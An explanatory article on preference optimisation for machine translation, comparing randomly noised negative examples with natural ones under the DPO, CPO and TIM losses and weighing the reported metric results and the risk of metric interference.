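# Negative Examples in Preference Optimisation: Artificially Noised Versus Natural

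## How does a model learn from a negative example?

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons. Each training item consists of a prompt and two outputs, one marked as better. Training shifts the model towards the better output and away from the worse one. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned language from a very large body of text and been trained to imitate good examples. Researchers have used it for tasks including dialogue, summarisation and machine translation.

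The negative, the worse output of a pair, can be a sincere attempt by a model or a person that fell short, or a good text that somebody damaged on purpose. Damaging a text takes almost no effort, but whether damaged texts can replace real failed attempts depends first on how training uses the negative.

### A preference pair

Take a German railway announcement and three English versions of it.

| | |
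|---|---|
| Source | Der Zug nach Prag fährt heute ausnahmsweise von Gleis 7 ab. |
| Preferred output | Just for today, the train to Prague leaves from platform 7. |
| Natural negative | Today the Prague train departs from platform 7. |
| Noised negative | Just for today, train the Prague to from platform 7. |

The word *ausnahmsweise* signals that platform 7 is an exception. The natural negative omits that detail but is otherwise a good translation, so it is near-perfect as well as natural. A human translator in a hurry, or a decent translation program, could have produced it. The last line is the preferred output after random edits, here one deletion ("leaves") and two swaps of neighbouring words, and nobody trying to translate would have produced it. This method comes from *Contrastive Preference Optimization* by Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), who deleted words with a probability of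 0.15 and swapped neighbours with a probability of 0.3. A preference pair contains the preferred output, written $y_w$ (for "winning"), and one of the two negatives, written $y_l$ (for "losing").

Omissions like the one in the railway example also occur in carefully made data. Xu and colleagues reproduce a Chinese sentence about Martelly and Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council from FLORES-200, a collection of human translations. The human version reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", without explaining what a CEP is. GPT-4's translation included the council's full name and the country. If the two translations were made into a preference pair, the human one would be the negative.

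### Imitation, and what it leaves out

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an output $y$ gives the probability of the whole output for a prompt $x$. Training works with the logarithm of that number, which turns the product into a sum:

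$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$. If an output has ten tokens, each with probability one half, its probability is about 0.001 and its log-probability is about −6.9. A log-probability closer to zero means a more likely output. A single very improbable token can greatly lower the sum.

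Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains the model to imitate given outputs. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the average negative log-probability of those outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This loss only has terms for outputs the model should copy. Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of the copied output must lower the probability of others, but the formula doesn't determine which ones. Training on the preferred railway sentence does not specifically lower the probability of the version without "just for today". The two sentences are so similar that the flawed one may well become more likely too.

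Xu and colleagues criticise SFT in translation for two reasons. First, it ties the model to the quality of its training texts, and human texts have faults, as the Martelly sentence shows. Second, even if better texts fixed that problem, the model would still receive no signal against translations that are, in their phrase, "good but not perfect".

### The DPO loss

The older way of using comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model to score outputs as people would, then adjust the language model until its outputs earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that doesn't need the separate reward model.

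Their derivation begins with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons. It makes the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depend only on the difference between two hidden rewards:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Next comes a known result about RLHF. For a given reward and drift penalty, the best possible model takes the probabilities of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplies each by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them to add up to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

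$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both outputs of a pair, so it cancels as soon as one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can work out. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the log-probability of an output under the model in training minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model. The DPO loss is then

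$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a copy of the model after SFT, and it stays frozen during training. $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy, and 0.1 is a common value. A positive $\Delta(y)$ means the output is now more likely than under the frozen copy. Rafailov and colleagues call $\beta\,\Delta(y)$ the implicit reward and write it $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. The loss falls as the preferred output's implicit reward rises relative to the negative's.

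The part that the negative plays is easiest to see in the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss changes when the parameters change:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the first term in the right-hand bracket pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up, as SFT would. The second term, which SFT lacks, pushes the log-probability of $y_l$ down. The factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how wrongly the model ranks the pair.

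At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half, however good or bad its negative. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-probability of the negative later rises by 10 relative to the frozen copy while that of the preferred output doesn't change, the model ranks the pair wrongly and the weight is 0.73. If the log-probability of the preferred output rises by 10 instead, the weight is 0.27. If it rises by 50, the weight is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further effect. Rafailov and colleagues regard the weight as important because a version without it could make the model's output degenerate.

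The derivation also assumes that the reference model generated both outputs of each pair. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) state in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that the equivalence with RLHF is exact when this holds. Human translations and outputs from other models break this condition. A sentence with its words out of order breaks it more severely, since a competent model would almost never generate one. For data from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the preferred outputs to narrow the mismatch. This helps with the preferred outputs but does not directly help with a strange negative.

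### The CPO loss

DPO has to keep two models in memory and run both on every pair. Contrastive preference optimisation, or CPO, is the variant that Xu and colleagues designed for translation, partly to avoid this cost. They replace the reference model with a uniform one, which assigns the same probability to every output. Its two terms then cancel, and the frozen copy is no longer necessary. To what is left they add the SFT loss on the preferred output:

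$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

The argument for dropping the reference model relies on an upper bound. If the reference model gave every preferred output a probability of 1, the DPO loss plus a constant would be at most the loss with a uniform reference, so reducing the uniform loss would also lower an upper bound on the DPO loss. This assumption is far from practice. DPO ordinarily uses the starting checkpoint as its reference, and since most sentences have several good translations, no sensible model puts all its probability on one.

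The second half of the formula comes from a behaviour cloning constraint, which keeps the model close to the distribution of the preferred data. Xu and colleagues express closeness as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The target is the same imagined model as before. It assigns $y_w$ a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the divergence reduces to $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which is the SFT loss again. They give this loss the same weight as the contrast between the two outputs.

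The contrastive term in both DPO and CPO depends only on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected outputs. DPO therefore sets no level for the probability of the preferred output, whereas CPO has an extra term that directly raises it. CPO also removes the reference model, so the weight on a pair in its contrastive term, $\sigma(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x))$, depends on raw log-probabilities and differs between pairs from the first step. Output length also matters because a log-probability is a sum over tokens, so a longer output tends to have a lower one, and CPO has no reference term to offset this.

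### Four properties behind the word "quality"

People who ask how good a negative should be may have any of four things in mind.

The absolute quality of a negative is the score a person, a metric or a model would give it without comparing it with the preferred output. The quality gap is the preferred output's score minus the negative's score. A pair with scores of 95 and 90 has the same gap as a pair with scores of 60 and 55, but the first pair trains the model away from a much better negative.

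Similarity of wording is separate from either. Deleting "Just for" from the preferred railway sentence leaves "Today, the train to Prague leaves from platform 7." This version loses the same detail as the natural negative in the table, and a judge would probably score the two about equally. Yet it repeats the preferred output almost word for word, while the natural negative rephrases it. This difference affects the gradient because, where two outputs open with the same tokens, the upward and downward pushes on those tokens cancel exactly, and the contrast acts only from the first difference onwards. In the pair with the noised negative, it starts at the word after "Just for today,".

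The last property is the negative's source, which may be the model in training (an on-policy negative), another model, a person, or an edit to a better text. Source and quality are easy to confuse. The sentence without "Just for" is an artificial negative because an edit produced it, yet it is nearly perfect. A weak translation program can produce gibberish without anyone corrupting its output, and that gibberish counts as natural.

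It is hard to change one of these properties without changing the others. If the preferred output is fixed, lowering the negative's absolute quality widens the gap by the same amount. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) faced this constraint in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* when they built training sets to study quality and gap separately. They scored chat answers with a reward model whose scale has no meaningful zero. In one set, the preferred outputs averaged −2.98 and the gap averaged 3.54, so the negatives averaged about −6.5. To shrink the gap to 1.92 with the same preferred outputs, they had to use negatives averaging about −4.9. To change the negatives' quality while keeping the gap constant, they had to change the preferred outputs' quality by the same amount. Their main experiments also vary the share of on-policy data, but not the similarity of wording.

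Compared with a typical natural negative, one made by adding random noise is worse in absolute terms, falls further below the preferred output in quality, shares more words with that output, and is made by editing existing text. If a model trained on noised negatives performs better or worse than one trained on natural negatives, the comparison alone cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

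### How researchers score outputs

Scores are necessary both to decide which output of a pair is better and to judge the model after training. The oldest translation score still in wide use is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Bleu*. It counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with human reference translations and penalises translations shorter than the references. Papineni (2002) points out in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that a fluent sentence that shares no words with the references scores zero.

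The COMET metrics are instead neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) presents a metric that compares a translation with both the source sentence and a human reference. The competition entry combined two models. Xu and colleagues report scores from wmt22-comet-da, the model that its developer, Unbabel, released and made the default.

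The KIWI metrics need no reference. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) introduced the original, KIWI-22, and *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) introduced larger versions, the biggest of which, KIWI-XXL, has about ten billion parameters. According to *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026), the network turns the source and the translation into two lists of numbers, and a small second network converts a comparison of the lists into a score. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) introduced XCOMET, which accepts the source, a reference or both. It marks the stretches of text that contain errors and gives a score between 0 and 1, which other researchers often multiply by 100. Metrics that need no reference are attractive when the human reference may be as poor as the Martelly sentence.

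A one-point difference means different things on different scales. Xu and colleagues, drawing on work by the metrics researcher Tom Kocmi and others, list the score gap needed between two translation systems before a metric's ranking of them can be expected to match human judgement 80% of the time.

| Metric | Compares the translation with | Difference for 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | 2.34 |
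| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.56 |
| KIWI-22 | source | 0.53 |
| KIWI-XXL | source | 1.24 |
| XCOMET | source, reference or both | 1.24 |

AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, is a common benchmark for chat models. A judge model based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer to produce a win rate. Such judges are biased towards long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one GPT-4 model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by asking it for detail instead of brevity. Their length-controlled version fits a regression that includes the difference in length, then sets that term to zero to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the same two prompts gave win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%.

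## What happened when natural negatives were replaced by noised ones in translation?

In the paper that introduced CPO, Xu and colleagues trained a translation model on natural negatives, then trained it again on noised ones. The natural negatives led to higher scores on all three metrics for translation both into and from English. The advantage was large for translation from English, but small enough for translation into English that people might not notice it.

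### Doubts about human references

The model was ALMA-13B-LoRA, which has 13 billion parameters. Haoran Xu and others had built it in 2023 from Meta's LLaMA-2 by training first on large amounts of non-English text and then on a small set of good human translations. It translated better than GPT-3.5 but not as well as GPT-4 or the winners of WMT, a yearly translation competition. Training it to imitate more human translations would help only if those translations were better than ALMA's own, so Xu and colleagues checked whether they were.

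ALMA and GPT-4 each translated 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200 in each of ten directions, into and from English for German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. KIWI-XXL and XCOMET then scored the two machine translations and the human translation of each sentence without using a reference.

The human translations scored lowest on both metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, when translating into English. Their KIWI-XXL average was 85.31, against 88.33 for ALMA and 89.21 for GPT-4, and ALMA's version scored higher than the human one for 73% of sentences on KIWI-XXL and 60% on XCOMET. When translating from English, the human translations scored highest on both metrics, with a KIWI-XXL average of 87.85, against 87.30 for GPT-4 and 85.62 for ALMA. ALMA's version still scored higher than the human one for 42% of sentences on KIWI-XXL and 35% on XCOMET.

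These comparisons are only as reliable as the metrics, but later human ratings also suggest that a human reference is not always the best translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. They add that the annotators' stylistic preferences may have affected this result.

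### From three translations to one pair

Each source sentence had three translations: the human reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's. Xu and colleagues averaged the KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores of each. They used the translation with the highest average as the preferred output $y_w$ and the one with the lowest as the negative $y_l$, and discarded the third. Any of the three, including the human reference, could therefore be the negative. For example, if the human reference averaged 91, GPT-4's translation 94 and ALMA's 88, GPT-4's would be the preferred output and ALMA's the negative.

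A negative chosen this way can be a very good translation. Xu and colleagues intended this because they wanted the model to learn to correct small faults, such as a missing detail, which it could not learn from negatives that were bad throughout.

Xu and colleagues report where the data came from, but not separately for preferred outputs and negatives. Depending on the language, ALMA supplied 31% to 46% of the data, GPT-4 35% to 44% and the human references 17% to 27%. The average scores suggest that the main source of negatives differed by translation direction. ALMA had the lowest average for translation from English, so many of those negatives were probably the model's own outputs. For translation into English, the human references had the lowest average and probably supplied many of the negatives. When Xu and colleagues removed ALMA's translations from the triplets and retrained, scores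 for translation from English dropped markedly. Removing GPT-4's translations did the most harm to translation into English.

The triplets yielded about 20,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues added 1,627 comparisons, excluding ties, in which human evaluators had chosen between Google Translate's and GPT-4's translations of English sentences into German and Chinese.

Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA and trained only 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size. They trained a single model on all ten translation directions, making one pass through the data in batches of 128, or roughly 170 updates. They tested the resulting model, ALMA-13B-R, on the WMT sets from 2021 for Icelandic and 2022 for the other languages. From English, it averaged 85.74 on KIWI-XXL, ahead of GPT-4 at 83.83 and the competition winners at 84.81. Into English, it averaged 82.43, just behind GPT-4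 at 82.60.

### The swap

To test whether the quality of the negatives mattered, Xu and colleagues kept each preferred translation and replaced the rejected one with a damaged copy of the preferred translation. They made the copy by randomly deleting and swapping words, a method from *Teaching Large Language Models to Translate with Comparison* (Zeng, Meng and colleagues, 2023). In the example from Xu and colleagues' conference slides, "I like eating apples" becomes "like apples eating".

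At a deletion probability of 0.15, a 20-word sentence loses three words on average and has about a 4% chance of losing none, so almost every sentence of ordinary length would be visibly broken.

The preferred translations stayed the same, so the SFT half of the CPO loss used the same examples in both runs. This is the design's main strength, because the runs then differ mostly in the negative examples used in the contrastive half.

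The table gives averages over the five languages. The second row shows a model that Xu and colleagues trained by SFT on the preferred translations, without any negatives.

| Training | Into English: KIWI-22 | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET | From English: KIWI-22 | From English: KIWI-XXL | From English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ALMA-13B-LoRA) | 80.53 | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.48 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
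| SFT on preferred data | 80.96 | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.57 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| CPO, noised negatives | 81.01 | 82.18 | 88.23 | 82.71 | 83.13 | 92.80 |
| CPO, natural negatives | 81.33 | 82.43 | 89.11 | 83.34 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

In translation from English, CPO with natural negatives raised KIWI-XXL by 3.08 points over the starting model. With noised negatives, the gain was 0.47 points, about 15% as large. Noised negatives produced 27% of the natural-negative gain on KIWI-22 and only 3% on XCOMET. In translation into English, noising reduced the gains much less. The KIWI-XXL gain fell from 0.93 to 0.68 points, 73% of the natural-negative gain, and the corresponding shares on the other two metrics were 60% and 63%.

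The results into English look less favourable to noise when compared with SFT. SFT, which only imitates the preferred translations, raised KIWI-XXL by 0.49, more than half the gain from CPO with natural negatives, and it scored slightly higher than CPO with noise on XCOMET. The noised model scores close to the SFT model in every column, with the largest difference being 0.71, on KIWI-XXL from English. This may be because the model was already very unlikely to write scrambled sentences.

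Since CPO contains the SFT loss, the SFT row is also a better baseline for judging what the negatives contributed. In translation from English, natural negatives added 3.32 KIWI-XXL points over SFT, and noised negatives added 0.71, about a fifth as much. The proportion was similar on the other two metrics, at 18% and 17%. In translation into English, natural negatives added only 0.44 KIWI-XXL points, too small a gain for a reliable comparison with noised negatives.

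But natural negatives did not help under every loss. When Xu and colleagues trained with plain DPO on the same data, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English fell to 82.07, below the starting model's score. SFT alone also lowered the score. Adding the SFT term to DPO raised it to 84.74. The large gain from English therefore needed both the SFT term and good negatives.

### Would people notice the difference?

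Xu and colleagues describe the effect of noising as a "substantial decline in performance" on every metric and in both translation directions. Their own threshold for a noticeable difference supports this only for translation from English. For 80% agreement with human judgement, the threshold is a gap of 1.24 points on KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, or 0.53 on KIWI-22.

In translation from English, the natural model leads the noised one by 2.61 on KIWI-XXL, 0.63 on KIWI-22 and 1.25 on XCOMET. All three leads pass the threshold, though the XCOMET lead does so by only 0.01. In translation into English, the leads are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.88, and none passes. By the same yardstick, people would agree with a KIWI-XXL lead of 0.25 between 55% and 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

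The method behind these thresholds comes from *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), which used human judgements on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. For each metric, the researchers grouped pairs with similar score gaps, counted how often the metric agreed with the human judges on which system was better, and fitted a curve. Almost none of the systems were built on large language models, so the thresholds may not apply exactly to ALMA. The paper also warns against rejecting a result because its estimate is low. The leads in translation into English are all in the same direction, and noise may well have done some harm there that was too small for these metrics to establish.

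The gap on XCOMET narrowly passes the threshold when the noised model is compared with the "natural" row, but that row's model was also trained on the human-labelled pairs, whereas the description of the noised data mentions only triplets. Xu and colleagues also report a model trained on natural triplets alone, which scored 93.95 on XCOMET when translating from English. The noised model trails that version by 1.15, a gap below the threshold. The KIWI-XXL result hardly changes, since the triplet-only model scored 85.75.

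Xu and colleagues do not report repeated runs of the noised and natural training, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance. The extra version with human-labelled pairs gives a rough idea of how much scores move when little has changed. Adding those pairs moved none of the six averages by more than 0.15, although scores for single directions moved by up to 0.44. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap of 2.61, but it could more plausibly explain the gap of 0.25 into English.

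### What else changed along with quality

Xu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the negatives matters. But replacing natural negatives with noised ones also changed the negatives' source and their similarity to the preferred outputs, as random noise generally does. The noised negatives were usually shorter too, which affects the CPO loss.

Several explanations therefore fit the result. The noised negatives may have been too bad, or too similar to the preferred output. Or their absolute quality may not have mattered, and the natural negatives may have helped because they contained mistakes that translators and models really make. Xu and colleagues give no metric scores for the noised sentences, so we don't know how much the noise lowered their quality.

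The experiment lacked two kinds of negative that would have helped separate these explanations: poor translations from a weak model, which are natural but low in quality, and good translations with one plausible detail removed, which are artificial but nearly perfect. A later study, *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024), varied the quality of the negatives without using random edits.

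The test also covered only one method of adding noise, at one strength. Deleting one word per sentence would have left many negatives readable and some nearly perfect, which might have changed the result. Xu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version of ALMA using CPO and natural negatives, and it improved too, but they report the noised comparison only for the larger model.

### The same metrics chose the data and judged the result

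Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to select the training pairs and to grade the trained models. A model could therefore score higher by learning whatever these metrics reward, without translating any better. They raise this concern and offer several replies.

They rebuilt the preference data using one metric at a time and retrained. Translating from English, the model scored 85.87 on KIWI-XXL when the pairs were selected with KIWI-XXL and 85.43 when they were selected with XCOMET. In both directions, the model scored slightly higher on the metric used to select its training pairs, but the advantage never exceeded 0.44, which is small beside the overall gain of 3.08 from English. Into English, the corresponding advantage on KIWI-XXL was 0.26, about the same as the natural model's lead over the noised one.

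Xu and colleagues also argue that CPO's gains cannot come from metric bias alone, because SFT and DPO on the same metric-chosen data lowered KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores for translation from English. This argument is weak, since a method that learns little from the pairs will also learn little about the metrics' biases.

Xu and colleagues also used BLEURT-20, a neural metric from outside the COMET family that compares translations with human references. ALMA-13B-R beat the starting model by 1.02 points when translating from English and 0.83 when translating into English. Both gains are below the 80% threshold of 1.07 that Kocmi and colleagues give for this metric, the first only slightly. For translation from English, BLEU fell from 31.87 to 27.03, though Xu and colleagues regard BLEU as outdated for strong models.

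Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the general problem metric interference and cite the CPO paper as one example. They studied metrics used in two other ways, to filter training data and to pick the best of 20 candidate translations. In both cases, the metric used for selection gave inflated scores, and so did related metrics. BLEURT correlates strongly with COMET, so it is a less independent check than it appears.

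When Pombal and colleagues used COMET to pick English–Chinese translations, COMET rose but BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. When they used COMETKIWI to filter the training data, BLEU rose along with the neural metrics. ALMA-13B-R looks more like the first case, with higher COMET-family scores and lower BLEU. The resemblance proves little, because Pombal and colleagues did not test preference optimisation and expect interference to be weaker when a metric affects only the training. They also caution that the agreement thresholds are too optimistic when there is interference, which casts more doubt on the XCOMET result, since it passed the threshold by only 0.01.

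Later, in the WMT25 evaluation, Kocmi and colleagues found that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but did considerably worse with human raters. They suggest that this may be because its developers had used the same XCOMET model as one of the training signals.

Metric bias could also favour natural negatives over noised ones. Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET to select both outputs in each natural pair, so the contrast between them reflects what those metrics score highly and what they score poorly. In the noised pairs, only the preferred output was selected this way, and random edits produced the other. Training on natural pairs would therefore fit the model more closely to any quirks in the two metrics. Xu and colleagues report neither BLEU nor BLEURT for the noised model, so the only evidence on the swap comes from three metrics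 in one family, two of which were also used to select the data.

Human ratings would avoid this problem, and Xu and colleagues collected some. Four people fluent in Chinese and English rated translations of 400 Chinese sentences, 100 each, on a scale from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. For each sentence they saw one translation from the starting model and one from ALMA-13B-R, unlabelled and in random order. The starting model averaged 4.86 and ALMA-13B-R averaged 5.16. Raters scored ALMA-13B-R higher on 37.5% of sentences and the starting model higher on 22.2%, and the rest were ties.

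The human ratings are good evidence that the full CPO recipe improved translation from Chinese into English. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the negatives, because SFT on the preferred data had already raised KIWI-22, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET in that direction. The raters also saw no output from the noised model and judged no translations from English, the direction in which noise lowered the metric scores most.

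## Do other translation studies agree?

Xu and colleagues took their noise recipe from Zeng and colleagues, who had already compared noised negatives with natural ones and found that the two kinds did about equally well. Later translation studies have either varied the quality of natural negatives or trained on only one kind of negative.

### Noise against a weak translator

TIM, a method from Zeng and colleagues, fine-tunes general-purpose language models to translate between English and either Chinese or German. Its core data is 45,433 human translations from past WMT competitions. To these they add examples with notes, which may be instructions to reverse the word order, dictionary entries, or requests for a translation with a particular kind of error. They also pair each output with a worse one and add a loss that trains the model to tell the two apart.

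They made the noised negatives by deleting words at random or swapping two words. They made the natural ones by fine-tuning a smaller model, such as the 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, and sampling a translation from it. The table gives BLEU and COMET-22 scores for BLOOMZ-7b-mt, a multilingual model with seven billion parameters. In these runs, training changed all its weights except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token.

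| Direction (BLEU / COMET-22) | Plain fine-tuning | TIM, noised negatives | TIM, small model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 23.08 / 78.95 | 24.11 / 79.70 | 24.51 / 79.71 |
| English to Chinese | 37.09 / 85.02 | 37.46 / 85.29 | 37.83 / 85.10 |
| German to English | 24.99 / 78.19 | 26.20 / 78.79 | 26.12 / 78.94 |
| English to German | 19.05 / 71.89 | 20.97 / 74.63 | 20.90 / 74.91 |

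Across both base models and all tuning methods, there are 20 comparisons between the two kinds of negative. The small model's samples gave the higher BLEU score in 14 of them, while noise gave the higher COMET score in 11, with one tie. The largest gaps were 0.87 on BLEU and 0.49 on COMET, below the 2.34 and 0.56 needed for 80% agreement with human judges.

LLaMA-2-7b had similar results on FLORES-200. With fixed embeddings, plain fine-tuning scored 26.41 BLEU from Chinese into English, noised negatives 26.47 and the small model's samples 26.13. From German into English, the same three methods scored 42.14, 42.24 and 42.91. The average COMET score over the four directions was 86.46 for plain fine-tuning, 86.60 for noised negatives and 86.48 for the samples, so neither kind of negative helped much on that metric.

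Part of TIM's advantage over plain fine-tuning came from the notes, not the negatives. When Zeng and colleagues kept the notes but removed the preference loss, BLOOMZ scored 23.76 BLEU from Chinese into English. Using the preference loss with noised negatives raised that score by 0.35, and using it with the small model's samples raised it by 0.75. The researchers also ran a detector for hallucination, meaning content in the translation with no basis in the source. Its token-level score fell from 9.53 without the preference loss to 9.39 with noise and 8.83 with the samples. They conclude that real model errors can provide "more meaningful training signals" than noise. The evidence is thin because it comes from one translation direction and the differences are small, but it agrees with the CPO experiment.

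### Why TIM and CPO may have given different results

Nobody seems to have tested why the two studies differ, so the explanations here are inferences from their designs. The loss functions are an obvious candidate. TIM takes the model's internal state at each token, $h_i$, and passes it through a small added layer, $r$, that turns it into a single score. The loss compares the two outputs position by position:

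$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TIM}}=\frac{1}{N-I}\sum_{i=I}^{N}\max\big(0,\;1-r(h_i^{w})+r(h_i^{l})\big)$$

Here $I$ is the position where the outputs first differ and $N$ is the length of the longer output. (The published formula has a minus sign in front, presumably a misprint, since it would reward the wrong ranking.) A position adds nothing to the loss once the preferred output's score there is at least 1 higher than the other's.

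This formula does not include the probability of the negative. Training can reduce the loss by making the added layer better at grading, which changes the model's translations only because grading and translating share the layers beneath it. CPO, by contrast, directly lowers the log-probability of the negative. TIM's added layer learned to grade well. When Zeng and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 version to rank translation systems for German and English, its rankings agreed with human rankings 72.8% of the time, level with COMET-22. If the negatives mainly improved this grading, their type may have mattered less for the translations.

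TIM's natural negatives were also probably much worse than those in the CPO experiment, which came from ALMA, GPT-4 and human translators. A model with 1.7 billion parameters is a weak translator, and random sampling makes its output worse. Even the trained 7-billion-parameter model's Chinese-to-English score fell from 24.51 to 22.75 BLEU when it sampled instead of using beam search, which keeps several candidate translations at each step. TIM may therefore have compared poor natural negatives with poor noised ones, whereas the CPO experiment compared good natural negatives with poor noised ones. If so, the two results are compatible, and a natural negative has no great advantage over a noised one unless it is a fairly good translation.

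Some of TIM's negatives may not have been worse translations. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the note requires a mistake in a place name, and the preferred output contains the mistake "South Gan", while the small model's "bad" output has the correct "southern Jiangxi". Such a pair teaches the model to follow the note rather than to translate well.

The starting models differed too. After plain fine-tuning, BLOOMZ scored 71.89 on COMET from English into German, while the WMT22 winner scored 87.4. A model as weak as BLOOMZ might still learn from broken sentences when ALMA, already a strong translator, would not. The two comparisons also had no metric in common, since Zeng and colleagues used only BLEU and COMET-22.

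### Better and worse samples from one model

*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* studies quality more directly by varying it among natural negatives, with the same ALMA model and CPO loss as Xu and colleagues. For each source sentence, the researchers sampled 50 translations from ALMA and scored them with XCOMET, without a reference. They took the preferred output from the samples that scored above the model's ordinary translation and the negative from those that scored below it. They built nine data sets by choosing higher- or lower-scoring samples within each range.

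The best results came from negatives that averaged about 90% of the ordinary translation's score, paired with preferred outputs at about 105%. Extremely poor or extremely good negatives did worse, as did pairs with too wide a gap in score. This supports Xu and colleagues' view that a negative should be a decent translation, but also suggests that it can be too good.

The differences were small, however. ALMA started at just under 90 on the WMT22 test, and the best recipe raised it to a little over 91. One data set had negatives averaging 75.4 and preferred outputs averaging 98.2, and the model trained on it scored 90.9. It therefore achieved roughly three quarters of the possible gain, even though its natural negatives were rather poor. In the CPO experiment, the models trained on noised negatives kept only about 42% of the XCOMET gain, averaged over both directions. Low quality may therefore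 not be the only reason noised negatives did badly. The comparison is loose, though, because a sentence with several words missing could score far below 75.

The researchers also changed the source of the outputs while keeping their scores almost the same. Pairs drawn from ALMA, GPT-4 and the human references averaged 97.2 for the preferred output and 87.9 for the negative. Pairs drawn only from ALMA's samples averaged 97.3 and 87.8.

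| CPO training pairs | XCOMET, into English | XCOMET, from English | KIWI-XXL, into English | KIWI-XXL, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sources | 89.95 | 92.75 | 81.89 | 83.60 |
| ALMA only | 89.35 | 92.69 | 81.80 | 82.91 |

The three-source pairs did slightly better throughout, but no gap reaches the 1.24 points needed for 80% agreement with human judges. With quality held steady, the source made little difference to these metrics. It mattered more for chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference. For translation out of English, chrF fell from 49.49 to 47.69 with three sources, but only to 49.02 with ALMA's samples. The experiment changed the source of both outputs in each pair, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the negative.

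Natural negatives can also do serious harm. Another run always used the human reference as the preferred output and a lower-scoring machine translation as the negative. For translation from English, SFT on the references raised XCOMET from 91.91 to 92.35, but CPO lowered it to 86.97. CPO includes the SFT term, so the contrast with the negatives must have caused the damage. Because every negative was a machine translation, the model may have reduced the loss by moving away from machine-like wording in general, including that of its own good translations.

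### Post-edited drafts as training pairs

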